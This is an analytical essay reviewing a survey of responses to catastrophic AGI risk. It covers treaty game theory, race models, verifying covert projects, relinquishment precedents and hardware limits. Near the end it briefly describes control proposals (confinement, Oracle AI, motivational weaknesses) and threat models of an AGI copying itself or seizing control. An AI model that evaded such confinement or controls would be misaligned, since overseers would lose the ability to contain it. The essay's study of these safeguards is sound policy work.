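This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the conflict Salib and Goldstein modelled between people and AGIs. Each country gains 20 by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and each gets 20 instead of 60. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a similar game between the United States and China. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other.

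Now suppose that each country has a probability *q* of catching the other in time. It then starts its own project, so both end up with the 20 they would get from an open race. Cheating on a country that keeps the treaty is worth

80(1 − *q*) + 20*q* = 80 − 60*q*,

which is less than 60 if *q* is above one third. Fairly unreliable detection can therefore be enough to sustain the treaty, even without any punishment beyond the return of the race.

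But even with detection, both countries will cheat if each expects the other to, because a country that complies while the other cheats gets only 20*q*. A country should comply only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to comply when *q* is one half, or at least 25% likely when *q* is two thirds.

Suspicion alone can therefore ruin a treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, claims that China wants AI arms control partly because it intends to cheat, while the rule of law would make the United States comply. It cites Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's during the Cold War. In this game, a government that was certain its rival would cheat would cheat too unless detection was perfect, even if it was wrong about the rival.

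A larger prize also requires much better detection. If successful cheating is worth 800 instead of 80, *q* must be above about 95%. Detection would also have to come early enough for sanctions to work, since Shulman and Armstrong warned that a covert intelligence explosion could make a country strong enough to withstand them.

The danger of AGI can instead make cheating less attractive. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses leaders who might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great wealth and power. Yudkowsky and Soares think the real danger is far greater, and that leaders who understood it would have much less reason to cheat. If a catastrophe is worth 0 in the original game, a 5% risk reduces the value of cheating on a compliant rival from 80 to 76, which is still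 better than the 60 from complying. Above a 25% risk, complying is better, even with no chance of detection.

That result holds only while the other country complies. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider guaranteed defeat worse. In the game, a country that holds back while its rival races gets nothing, so any chance of winning safely makes racing better. The danger can stop a race that has already begun only if leaders think extinction is worse than defeat. Most people probably do, since defeat leaves survivors, but leaders may care more than their populations do about losing power.

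### A formal model of the race

Miller also expected companies to race one another. He argued that the more developers there were, the more risks each would take, because each would reason that someone else might otherwise take the risk first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, October 2013) formulated a version of this argument mathematically three months after the survey appeared as a report.

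In the model, each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus safety is highest builds AI first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability matters more, and a team gains less by neglecting safety.

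A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so it expects to gain ε*se*/μ. But if it would have won anyway, it has added to the risk of disaster for nothing, which costs it ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

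*s* = μ/(*en*),

or 1 if this is greater than 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *s*. More teams and more enmity therefore both make a disaster more likely, unless capability matters so much that every team chooses complete safety.

The next table uses the model's formulas with μ = 2.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
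| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know its position has no particular reason to gamble. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut safety to compensate. If they know everyone's, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind.

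Adding teams can lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and μ at 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a race that no team can leave and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. The result about information also poses a problem for arms control, because inspectors tell each side how much progress the other has made. But the model has no treaty that this information could help enforce, whereas in Miller's problem, detection makes compliance worthwhile. Armstrong and colleagues recognised that secrecy could make agreement harder, and suggested building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which would reduce enmity or the number of teams.

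### Waiting for an "AGI Sputnik"

Governments may not negotiate seriously until they believe that AGI is possible. Goertzel and Pitt used the term "AGI Sputnik", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, for an achievement that would convince the public and policymakers that useful human-level AGI could arrive in the short to medium term. They argued that no government would give up the benefits of narrow AI because of a speculative danger until that happened, and that by then AGI would look too valuable to ban and developers would move faster than diplomats. The one exception they saw was if the breakthrough proved misleading and severe technical problems delayed AGI long enough for countries to agree on a treaty.

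The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is probably the closest thing to an AGI Sputnik so far. Diplomats have since had nearly four years, longer than the argument might suggest, but have not agreed on binding limits on AGI. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. In September the two countries agreed to hold talks (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but they are still far from limiting what either may build.

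Even if governments agreed, companies and other interest groups would try to influence the rules. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist Dennis Mueller, among others, on how strongly lobbying affects legislation. They expected some groups to profit from faster AGI development and others from slower development, so lobbying would make the outcome uncertain but not necessarily weaken the rules.

The rules would also need support from the people they govern. Sotala and Yampolskiy feared that developers who thought the danger exaggerated would follow only the letter of the law. They concluded that advocates might have to persuade governments and also the much larger group of people working in AGI-related fields. This would be difficult, but it would also help with detection. If a secret project had hundreds of staff, any of them who believed in the rules could report it, provided they could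 speak safely. Speaking safely would be hard in an authoritarian country.

### Reasons to expect cooperation

Sotala and Yampolskiy also report reasons for optimism. Shulman argued that AGI could be so destabilising that world leaders would cooperate more than usual. He and Armstrong compared AGI with nuclear weapons. Deterrence has been stable, and existing nuclear powers protect their allies, so one more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat. But an AGI project threatens every country, including the one that runs it, because it may cause an accident or give one state lasting dominance. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, but would find it harder to coordinate.

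This argument works only if leaders believe in the danger. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would require strong evidence of very high near-term risks, because AI could also bring enormous benefits. They were more hopeful about agreements to develop AI carefully and share the gains, which would remove part of the reason to race. Mark Gubrud expected cooperation to become considerably harder, because automation could make countries more self-reliant and leave each with less to lose if relations broke down.

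### How easily could a country hide an AGI project?

McGinnis and Miller argued that AGI would be much easier to hide than nuclear weapons, which require substantial infrastructure. Goertzel and Pitt added that other countries can observe the physical effects of nuclear tests from a distance. Shulman and Armstrong wrote that AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and computers throughout every participating country. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less convinced, noting that cutting-edge research usually requires major investments, which governments might detect without elaborate surveillance.

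A country would find it very hard to build an AI project as large as the biggest ones of 2026 without other governments noticing. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (Epoch AI, 2026) lists Colossus 2 as the largest in operation, at about 946 megawatts, which is close to the output of a large nuclear reactor. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips also needs cooling, networking and a concentrated supply chain.

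But seeing a data centre doesn't reveal what its owners use it for. The same chips may run commercial products, permitted research and military programmes. A developer might also split a forbidden training run among several companies or countries, so that no single site appeared to break the rules.

A second difficulty is that developers need less computing each year to produce a given capability. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued for four years, the requirement would fall by a factor of 64, and a training run that now needs all 946 megawatts would need about 15, even without better chips. The estimate is uncertain, and the result would be about 1 megawatt with a halving time of 5 months or nearly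 90 with one of 14 months. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, which is only an indirect guide to dangerous abilities.

The size of the leading projects helps a great deal if an agreement is meant to stop a country from secretly overtaking everyone else, since a country that reproduces a capability four years late is still behind. But falling costs are a serious problem for an agreement meant to stop everyone from ever building AGI. The leading projects would stop advancing while secret ones became cheaper, until a project small enough to hide could pass them. Restrictions on research would probably slow the fall in costs, but inspectors would still have to look for smaller projects as time went on.

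### What inspectors would learn

Countries may refuse inspections even if inspections work. In early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley uses this episode to argue that governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept, even with better instruments.

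*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security in every agreement with monitoring. Records of chip use could show whether a country had kept within a computing limit, but also how quickly it could mobilise its computers for a military project and which facilities it relied on. Daley thinks the problem can reinforce itself. A government that fears spying releases less information, which leaves its rival more uncertain, and the rival then demands more access. Better software for analysing the records could make this worse, because it would find more secrets as well as more violations.

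According to the survey, Shulman had suggested getting around the problem with machine inspectors, which could have unlimited access to state secrets if they could communicate only information about treaty violations. Daley discusses a more modest version, in which chips use cryptography to prove how their owners have used them without revealing the details of training. Researchers have measured and reduced unwanted disclosure in six limited tasks, but this doesn't show that such methods would withstand a hostile state.

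Shulman's version would require both countries to trust the inspector. If it were an AGI, they would need to know that it was safe and that neither had tampered with it, so someone would already need to have solved much of the safety problem. A narrow system would require less trust, but would probably understand less of what it inspected. Shulman and Armstrong also imagined a country using early AI to enforce safety rules on everyone else and so slow later steps in AI development. This might work, but one country would first have to gain a decisive advantage, which its rivals would be racing to prevent.

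### Mass surveillance

If dangerous projects became small enough to fit into ordinary buildings, monitoring large data centres would no longer be enough. Shulman suggested that narrow AIs or early AGIs could analyse information from mass surveillance and wiretapping to make sure nobody was developing more advanced designs. Goertzel and Pitt discussed a network of AGIs that would watch the world and stop any other AGI from suddenly gaining too much power.

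Sotala and Yampolskiy considered large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and doubted that the public would accept it for AGI risk alone. But governments and companies were already collecting more and more information about people for other reasons, and Miller noted that intelligence agencies were investing heavily in AI to analyse it. A society that already had such surveillance might use it to police AGI too. The survey mentions two ideas for protecting civil liberties under these conditions. The engineer Steve Mann and his colleagues proposed *sousveillance*, in which private individuals record their own lives and watch the authorities in return. The writer David Brin argued that people might have to redesign their institutions to keep some privacy in a "transparent society".

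The philosopher Mark Walker warned that people would sabotage a surveillance system that invaded their privacy too much. He proposed that cameras automatically remove images of people but keep images of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that anyone could make this work, because researchers had repeatedly identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data. The proposal would work even less well for AGI than for bombs, since a computer running a forbidden program looks the same as any other.

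False alarms would also make monitoring difficult. Suppose a system watches a million computer installations, ten of which house secret AGI projects. It detects 99% of the secret projects and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other installations. Investigators would receive about 1,000 false alarms and ten real ones. At the same error rate, watching 1,000 large data centres would produce about one false alarm. Monitoring is therefore far more practical, and intrudes on far fewer people, while dangerous projects still need large data centres.

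## Relinquishing the technology

Supporters of regulation assume that people can develop AGI acceptably under the right limits. A few writers rejected this and wanted people to give up developing AGI altogether, which Sotala and Yampolskiy call *relinquishment*. They think it may be the oldest response to the danger, because their first example is a letter from 1863.

### Calls to stop

Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep near Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines* in a local newspaper, The Press, under the name "Cellarius". He argued that machines evolve, with usefulness to people taking the place of the natural selection that acts on animals. The watch, for instance, had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He expected machines to become the superior race and urged people to destroy all of them immediately.

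According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Butler feared that machines would otherwise wipe out humanity. In the letter, though, he predicted that people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought they would probably live better than before, since machines would need them for repairs and reproduction, but he objected to their servitude. His fear is therefore closer to the survey's gradual route to catastrophe, in which people come to depend on machines they can no longer replace.

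Butler also wrote that if destroying the machines was impossible, people were already enslaved. The letter is partly a joke, but it raises the serious problem that people can most easily give up a technology before they depend on it, when they have the least evidence that it is dangerous. John Osborne notes that Butler reworked the letter for his 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The country in the novel has destroyed all machinery less than 271 years old, a limit its people reached through a series of compromises.

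Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, revived the idea in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay in Wired. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might copy themselves. He considered building defences, but thought their side effects would be at least as dangerous as the technologies. He concluded that the only option left was to limit development by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

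Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. The United States had realised that such weapons were hard to develop but easy to copy, so its own research could arm its enemies. This reasoning fits AGI well, because anyone who stole the software could run it. Joy admitted that the three technologies he discussed would be harder to control than nuclear weapons. The commercial and military uses of these technologies are difficult to separate, so inspectors would need unprecedented access. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if doing so would harm them personally.

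The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued mainly against genetic engineering, but wanted AGI research to stop too. He listed societies that had stopped a technology to rebut the claim that nobody can. Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun thought AGI would force society to replace its human-centred values with a dual system of robot and human values. To avoid this, they considered banning AGI, permanently or until somebody found a way to settle conflicts between the two sets of values.

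De Garis expected people to go to war over whether to build AGI. George Annas, a health law expert, and his co-authors predicted that genetic engineering would lead to war between ordinary humans and engineered "posthumans", and wanted to ban human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that anyone who accepts this argument could extend it to AGI. But de Garis's prediction is also a reason to be careful with bans, since people who badly wanted AGI might fight to overturn one.

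### Hughes and Kurzweil

James Hughes thought that outlawing a technology would only move it to other countries. He also rejected biological weapons as a precedent, because no country gave up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, and none should. A government can ban weapons and keep vaccines, but Hughes saw no such line between safe and dangerous AGI research.

Kurzweil replied to Joy in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. He accepted relinquishment in principle and asked how much people should give up. Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, wanted to abandon all modern technology, which Kurzweil considered neither desirable nor feasible. He also opposed giving up whole fields. Nanotechnology, for example, results from a trend towards miniaturisation across all of technology, so there is no single project to stop. He argued that a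 ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people.

Kurzweil did accept *fine-grained relinquishment*, which means banning particular dangerous features and allowing the rest. He cited guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, under which researchers would agree not to build physical machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another rule would require self-copying machines to get their copying instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them, so that the server's operators could stop the copying.

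Rules like these work best if the dangerous feature is easy to identify and the product is still useful without it. A tiny machine that builds medicines, for example, doesn't need to reproduce in the wild. But people want AGI because it can handle almost any task, and that generality also makes it dangerous. Some narrower bans could still help, such as forbidding AGIs to copy themselves onto other machines or to control nuclear weapons, though a capable AGI might find other routes to disaster.

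Kurzweil took some comfort from the history of computer viruses. People had feared that viruses would destroy the networks they spread through, but defences improved, and the damage stayed small compared with the benefits of computers. He expected people to respond far more seriously to something that could kill. This is reassuring only if people can learn from early failures. Programmers improved antivirus software after thousands of attacks, but nobody could improve the defences after an AGI had seized control of the world.

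Sotala and Yampolskiy report that most writers rejected broad relinquishment. Max More, a founder of the futurist magazine *Extropy*, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*.

### The verdict

Sotala and Yampolskiy also reject proposals to relinquish AGI, writing that "we do not consider them to be a viable class of proposals". They give three reasons. Relinquishment has many of the same problems as regulation, but to a greater extent. Nobody has ever relinquished a general, multi-use technology like AGI "for good". And there seem to be no theoretical reasons to think that relinquishment would work in the future. The 2013 report and the journal version give the same verdict.

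"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" is much harsher on relinquishment than on regulation, which it supports despite the difficulties. A ban requires people to give up more, so governments and companies have more reason to resist it or cheat. However, violations might be easier to prove. Inspectors cannot easily tell what a large data centre is used for, but if a treaty banned all data centres above a certain size, finding one would be enough.

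The verdict also covers fine-grained relinquishment, although Kurzweil proposed it as an alternative to broad bans. The survey's reasons apply much less to a ban on one dangerous feature. In practice, such a ban would be a form of regulation, which Sotala and Yampolskiy support.

### Six precedents

McKibben's examples were Chinese seafaring, Japanese firearms, the insecticide DDT, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and genetically modified crops. Joy and Hughes argued over biological weapons.

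| Case | What people gave up | How long it lasted | Main reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese seafaring | State expeditions across the Indian Ocean | Centuries | Cost; threats on the northern border |
| Japanese firearms | Unlicensed gun-making and most military use | About 250 years | Keeping power over rivals; long internal peace |
| DDT | Use on farms, but not against malaria | Since the 1970s in many countries | Harm to wildlife |
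| CFCs | Nearly all production | Since 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | Most cultivation, but not imports | Since the late 1990s | Public opposition; caution about risks |
| Biological weapons | Weapons, but not biotechnology | Since 1975 under a treaty, with violations | Doubtful military value; danger of spread |

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions, some of which reached East Africa. The court then stopped sending them. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that China now has a navy, but this shows only that the decision wasn't permanent. China also hadn't renounced seafaring in general. Smugglers kept trading while private overseas trade was illegal, and the government legalised much of it in 1567. A more serious problem for McKibben's argument is that other countries kept improving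 their ships. Portuguese sailors reached the Chinese coast in the 1510s, and the British navy helped defeat China in the war of 1839 to 1842. A country that gave up AGI while others kept developing it could become similarly vulnerable much sooner.

Japan's case is more impressive, but also more disputed. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them in large numbers. In the seventeenth century the Tokugawa government required a licence to make guns, and development nearly stopped. Noel Perrin made the story famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Later historians pointed out that villagers kept many guns for hunting and protecting crops, and that local lords kept stocks of them, so Japan never fully relinquished firearms. The survey responds that Japan fought in the Second World War, but this again shows only that the restriction ended. It had lasted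 while Japan was at peace and limited its contact with foreigners, and it collapsed after American warships arrived in 1853.

The bans on DDT and CFCs have not failed, but Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that both chemicals had reasonable alternatives, while AGI probably has none. This is a good answer, though it may be too strong. Narrow AI could translate documents and help design drugs, so a country could give up AGI and keep some of its benefits. But a company that expects AGI to do almost any job will not consider narrow AI an adequate substitute.

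Illegal CFC emissions are also easier to detect than an illegal AGI project would be. CFCs spread through the atmosphere, where instruments all over the world can measure them, while an AGI project would leave no such trace. In 2018, scientists reported from these measurements that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell.

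On genetically modified crops, the survey replies that the United States grows them widely. That shows failure if the aim was to stop cultivation worldwide, but not that Europe failed to stop it at home. More than half of the EU's member states used a 2015 law to opt out of growing the crops. Similar national success with AGI would offer little protection, since an unsafe AGI in one country could endanger all the others. Europe also imports large amounts of genetically modified soya for animal feed. A country that banned AGI development might likewise buy AGI services from abroad, which would help fund the work it had banned.

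The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union signed the treaty but secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, which the treaty had no inspection system to expose. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet violation is a stronger objection than Hughes's, because it concerns the part of biotechnology that governments had actually promised to give up. Still, most countries have kept the promise.

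Sotala and Yampolskiy are therefore right that none of these cases involves the permanent, worldwide abandonment of a general technology. But this is weak evidence that relinquishment would fail, because hardly anybody has tried to relinquish one. One simple way to estimate a success rate from few attempts is Laplace's rule of succession, which begins by treating every possible rate as equally likely. After *n* attempts and no successes, it gives the next attempt a chance of

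1 / (*n* + 2).

The chance of success is 50% with no past attempts, 20% after three failures, and about 8% after ten. The 50% is too high to take literally, since the absence of attempts is itself a bad sign. Governments probably valued electricity and computing too much to try giving them up. But a government that expected AGI to kill its citizens might value it much less.

### Does a ban have to last for ever?

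The phrase "for good" sets a very high standard, because even a thousand-year ban would fail it if the ban then ended. It also leaves out an option the survey had just described, in which Weng and colleagues considered a ban that would last only until a particular problem was solved. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, criticises people who worry about AI for treating a temporary delay as worthless. She considers this a bad mental habit, because real outcomes depend on finite amounts.

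A temporary ban could be enough if safety researchers used the time well. Suppose again that safety research needs another 30 years and AGI is 20 years away. During a ban, safety research continues at a fraction *a* of its normal speed. Developers stop working on AGI, but other progress, such as better chips, still brings it closer by *b* years for every year of the ban. A ban of *D* years lets safety research finish first if

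30 − *aD* < 20 − *bD*, or *D* > 10 / (*a* − *b*).

| | AGI comes no closer during the ban | AGI comes three months closer each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research at full speed | More than 10 years | More than 13.3 years |
| Safety research at half speed | More than 20 years | More than 40 years |

If *b* is as large as *a*, no ban is long enough. The case for a temporary ban therefore depends heavily on whether researchers can make progress without advanced systems to study and whether governments also restrict hardware. A ban of 10 to 40 years is hard to achieve, but several of the historical restrictions lasted that long.

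### Later research on restraint

In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for the legal website Verfassungsblog, Matthijs Maas gives many more examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Inventors in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. In a forum comment, Maas said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which needed much more analysis.

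Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint occurs, because they remember the dangerous weapons that governments built better than the ones governments decided against. People may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, even if the government stopped because of a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between departments.

This correction is fair, but a long list can overstate how often people have held back from a technology. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel questioned one of Maas's examples, that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine. He thought batteries were a likelier explanation, since their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. If he is right, drivers chose petrol cars because they were better, not out of restraint. The same doubt applies to any case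 in which the technology may have been too expensive or too poor to be worth having.

Nuclear weapons are among the most relevant cases because governments wanted them badly. Maas reports that 31 to 38 countries undertook or considered nuclear weapons programmes and that most abandoned them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, so roughly 71% to 76% gave up. That is far better than many people expected in the 1960s, but it would fail the survey's test in a hard takeoff, when even one remaining project might be too many.

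Grace concentrates on technologies with large economic value. She lists nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering among those that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. American regulators prohibited human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacteria killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Human gene editing is the best counterexample to Hughes. It could make a country more competitive, yet scientists have barely pursued it anywhere, even though governments have no explicit agreement to avoid it. Chinese authorities imprisoned a researcher who edited the genes of babies in China.

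Most of these cases involve delay, and none offers a reward like the one people expect from AGI. Edited genes would take decades to benefit an economy, whereas AI companies already earn money from each improvement. Maas similarly argues that governments found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop, had uncertain results and earned nothing along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or if the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weak or absent for AI, and that AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. He still considers restraint a key backup in case researchers cannot make AI safe.

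Grace also objects to a double standard among people who worried about AI, who were willing to attempt the enormous task of designing a safe superintelligence but dismissed slowing AI down as too difficult. This criticism partly applies to the survey, because Sotala and Yampolskiy encourage work on safe AGI, which has no precedent for success, yet count the lack of precedent against relinquishment. They might reply that failed safety research at least leaves useful knowledge behind, but a failed attempt at a ban could leave registration and inspection systems that are also useful.

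Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, commented on Grace's essay that her examples of slowing AI down vary widely and that some hardly count. Grace includes both moving researchers from dangerous projects to safer ones and halting whole categories of work. A company could accept the first but not the second. Evidence that scientists sometimes change direction therefore only weakly supports a broad ban, though it does support milder measures that Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss under regulation.

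The survey's claim that no theory supports relinquishment is also too sweeping. Grace argues that if an AI would probably destroy its makers, they would be better off without it, and no deep economic force is pushing them to build it. They might still build it by mistake, or because they disagree about the danger. The economist Matt Clancy, in a review of whether technologies are inevitable, describes a vast range of possible inventions that people explore haphazardly. A few get an early lead, often by chance, and then keep attracting more work. This suggests that a society could remain on a path without AGI for a long time. But Clancy also gives reasons to doubt this, such as the possibility that few inventions are useful and that people can reach them by many routes. Chance is also a better explanation for why people overlook a technology than for why they would give up one that everybody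 already wants.

### Processors and chip factories

Society could try to relinquish AGI by controlling something physical, the hardware it would run on. In *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (2008), Anthony Berglas warned that a computer about as good at programming as people are could start an intelligence explosion. He thought evolution suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI would probably destroy humanity. He expected computers as powerful as human brains very soon, so he wanted to outlaw the production of more powerful hardware, make new processors weaker and destroy existing ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy report in a footnote, without giving his reasons, that he later stopped believing that anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

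Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, makes a more detailed case in *Slowing Moore's Law*. *Moore's law* is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This pace depends on factories that very few companies can afford. A leading factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. TSMC of Taiwan later planned one for $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars. Twenty manufacturers could make chips with 130-nanometre features, but only five could make chips with the much smaller features used in 2012. One factory used 55 to 65 megawatts of power. Governments could easily find such factories, and individuals could not build them at home.

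Restrictions might encourage companies to build smaller factories in more places. Branwen replies that chipmakers save so much by producing on a large scale that small factories would be far more expensive, and higher prices would themselves slow progress. He adds that the steady progress of the previous 60 years doesn't show that the industry would survive an attack, because no government had seriously tried to stop it and several had subsidised it. He acknowledges that slowing progress would do serious harm, since slower economic growth keeps people in poverty, which causes deaths.

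The essay is an odd source for a ban on AGI, because Branwen was mainly interested in delaying uploads. Uploads would probably need more computing power than AGI, so a limit on hardware could cause AGI to arrive first. He also declined to argue that anyone should impose such a limit, and asked only whether it would work.

Developers now rely on vast amounts of computing to build their most capable systems, so his argument applies to AGI more directly than he expected. Chipmaking has also become more concentrated. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, showing that a government can use this bottleneck against a rival. China responded by investing more in its own industry. Relinquishment would require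 the countries that control the bottleneck to limit themselves too.

Suppose that chips become twice as powerful every two years, and that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. Together, these would double effective computing power twice a year, so a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, would take five years. If governments froze chips at their present power, algorithms alone would provide 1.5 doublings a year, and the same improvement would take 6.7 years instead of five. Destroying nine tenths of all existing processors would set progress back by another 3.3 doublings, which better algorithms would make up in 2.2 years.

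The delay would probably be longer, because researchers need computers to discover and test better algorithms, and companies could no longer make progress by buying more chips. But hardware limits alone would be unlikely to stop AGI for good. They might support a temporary ban, especially if governments also restricted the research.

Sotala and Yampolskiy mention Branwen's argument in one sentence but do not answer it in their verdict. The argument is the kind of theoretical reason they say they could not find. It is also a partial answer to Hughes, since inspectors can count chip factories without deciding which research is dangerous, and a company cannot easily move a $26 billion factory to another country.

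## The overall ranking and the limits of the classification

Sotala and Yampolskiy reject two of the five options, doing nothing and relinquishing AGI, and see some value in the other three. They don't rank the options, but their verdicts differ in strength, and each verdict depends on a condition.

| Option | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | Unreasonable | Nobody can be confident that AGI is remote or harmless, that useful work is impossible now, or that extinction would not matter |
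| Integrate AGI into society | Less urgent than work on safe AGI | Integration needs a soft takeoff, and safe AGIs to enforce the rules |
| Regulate research | Worth supporting, though the best approach is unclear | Countries must agree, and must be able to check on one another |
| Enhance humans | Possibly useful, but not enough alone | Uploads must arrive before AGI and be trustworthy |
| Relinquish the technology | Not viable | Nobody has given up a comparable technology for good, and there seems to be no theoretical reason to expect it |

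In its conclusion, "Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" broadly agrees with writers who want to fund more research into safe AGI as the "primary solution". It still supports regulation, but admits that regulation may be infeasible, because AGI is so valuable and treaties are so hard to verify that the result could be "unstoppable arms races". Uploading might give people more time by reducing the head start AGIs would have over them. Integration might become possible later, once research had shown how to constrain AGIs. Relinquishment appears in the conclusion only in a chart of every proposal.

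### Two lists of promising proposals

The introduction to the journal version also lists the most promising proposals, and the two lists don't quite match. Both cover AGI design as well as society, so they use some terms from the technical half of the survey:

- *Confinement* keeps an AGI in a closed environment with little access to the outside world. People might ask it only questions that they could in principle answer themselves, such as which of two possible cancer cures to pursue first.
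- An *Oracle AI* is an AGI that does nothing except answer questions.
- *Motivational weaknesses* make an AGI easier to control without giving it better values. For example, an AGI whose goal takes few resources to satisfy completely has little reason to seize more.
- *Human-like architectures* copy mechanisms from the human brain.
- *Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a program has some property, such as keeping its goals when it rewrites itself.

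| Proposal | Introduction | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | Promising in the medium term | Might help somewhat, but may be infeasible |
| Enhancement, or "merging with machines" | Promising in the medium term | Might help somewhat, but probably not enough alone |
| Confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses | Promising in the medium term | Promising as help for a cautious team |
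| Value learning | Promising in the long term | The most reliable approach, if it can work |
| Human-like architectures | Promising in the long term | Less reliable, but possibly easier to build |
| Formal verification | Not listed | Very important, whatever the design |
| Funding safety research | Not listed separately | The primary solution |

"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" ranks regulation and enhancement level with the medium-term design proposals in its introduction, but behind them in its conclusion. Part of the difference comes from labelling. In the introduction, "regulation" refers to a whole section of the survey, which includes funding for safety research. The conclusion treats funding separately, puts it first and expresses more doubt about restrictions. Someone who read only the introduction would probably overestimate the survey's support for restricting research.

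The conclusion's ranking is open to question. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses would not stop other people from building unsafe AGIs. Such methods would solve the whole problem only if every successful AGI project used them, at least until somebody developed safe AGI.

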